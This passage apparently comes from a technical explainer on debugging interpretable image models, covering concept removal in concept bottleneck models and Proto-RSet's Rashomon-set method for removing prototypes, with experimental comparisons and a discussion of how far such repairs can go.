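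Removing a concept adds a complication because the old and new models have different numbers of outputs, so the method sets the concept to zero instead. With a linear label predictor, a concept fixed at zero adds nothing to any class score, so the loss is the same as if the concept were absent. The method first updates the concept encoder, then estimates how each training example's new concept scores would change the label predictor, and finally drops the zeros. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same derivation.

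This approach suits a builder who has found incorrect concept labels and wants to remove their influence. It is less suitable for removing shortcuts, because even a perfect estimate would only match the result of ordinary retraining on the same data. In Enouen and Galhotra's experiments, background information re-entered the model through other concepts after such retraining.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* avoids retraining in a different way. Many sets of weights can give a model nearly the same accuracy, and its tool, Proto-RSet, looks among them for one that satisfies the user. The tool keeps the image network and the prototypes fixed and considers only the final weights $w$. If $w^*$ are the best weights, $\ell^*$ is their loss, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss there, the acceptable weights are approximately those with

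$$\tfrac12 (w - w^*)^\top H\, (w - w^*) \;\le\; \theta - \ell^*$$

where $\theta$ is now the highest loss allowed, usually 10 percent above the best. These weights form an ellipsoid. To remove a prototype, the tool looks for points in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there are none, it tells the user that removal would cost too much accuracy. Users can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight.

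A small example shows when removal is possible. Suppose two prototypes both have a best weight of 1, and the loss may rise by 0.2. Let

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large off-diagonal entries mean that the two prototypes tend to respond to the same images. If the first weight drops to 0, the best value for the second is 1.9, and the loss rises by only 0.19, so the tool allows the removal. If the off-diagonal entries were 0, the second prototype could not compensate, so the loss would rise by 1 and the tool would not allow it. The same thing happened in a real network, where removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. This is harmless if the second prototype shows something relevant, but if both respond to the same artefact, the user has to remove both.

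The researchers compared Proto-RSet with ProtoPDebug on CUB photographs, after adding coloured squares to the training images of 100 of the 200 species. Thirty-one people recruited online removed prototypes that focused on the squares, an average of 81 each out of the network's 1,509. The table shows the results of applying their choices with each method.

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
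|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | under 0.1 minutes | −6.4 ± 2.9 points |
| Deletion and retraining of the final weights | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 points |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 points |

ProtoPDebug did slightly better on average, but its results varied so much that some models lost a lot of accuracy. Proto-RSet was faster and more predictable, and it guarantees that removed prototypes have no weight. With one participant's feedback, Proto-RSet left seven prototypes that focused on squares, all of which the participant had overlooked, while ProtoPDebug left 21.

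The accuracy figures come from photographs without squares, where removing the shortcut should have helped if it had been causing errors, but Proto-RSet did not improve accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the tool makes the changes a user requests with little computation, but not that these changes make predictions more reliable.

In a second test, the researchers used the tool on a skin lesion classifier with 21 prototypes. They removed nine that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. The tool warned against removing a tenth prototype. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent.

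They present this as a benefit of the warning, since it prevented an unexpected loss. But the warning means only that the model has no adequate substitute among its current prototypes. The prototype may still be invalid, because it had seemed to rely on something other than the lesion. The tool can add random patches from the training images as new candidates. If these do not help, the builder needs different training data or a better encoder.

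### Limits of these repairs

All of these methods depend on somebody recognising the fault, and people can miss even obvious ones. In the Proto-RSet study, 51 people completed the task of finding coloured squares. The researchers rejected 20 of them for finding at most two of the 27 clearest cases or for removing too many unrelated prototypes. Only four people earned the bonus for finding and correcting every error within 30 minutes. These participants knew exactly what to look for, and Enouen and Galhotra's students knew that the written concepts included some suspicious ones, whereas a radiologist examining a new model has no such hint.

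Wrong feedback can do harm, because the methods apply it the same way as correct feedback. If a user rejected "duck-like body" as a reason to call something a water bird, CBDebug would weight the photographs to make that concept useless for the prediction. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that inaccurate or malicious feedback can cancel the gains, but they did not measure how many mistakes the method tolerates. Low agreement between reviewers is a reason to have several people judge each concept, as Bontempelli and colleagues did with their groups of ten.

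CBDebug also treats a concept as wrong for the whole task. In the earlier example, it would remove snow as evidence for both "winter" and "wolf", whereas ProtoPDebug can forbid it for "wolf" alone.

Deleting a concept is also the wrong repair when the model needs that concept but detects it badly, as with "bone spurs" in the invented X-ray model. CBDebug would make the label independent of the faulty score without training the encoder to detect spurs. A user can reject the scanner mark by itself only after the model has a separate concept for it.

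Finally, the benchmarks contain biases that the researchers already knew about. They could include the background in the concept list, and they added bird attributes to the Waterbirds list to give the model something valid to use after a correction. They could also measure success on the right groups, because the datasets record each photograph's background. Hospital staff who don't know about a bias in their data can't plan for it in these ways. If nobody has recorded which scanner took each film, staff cannot calculate the accuracy for each scanner, and a repair that left the problem in place could look successful.
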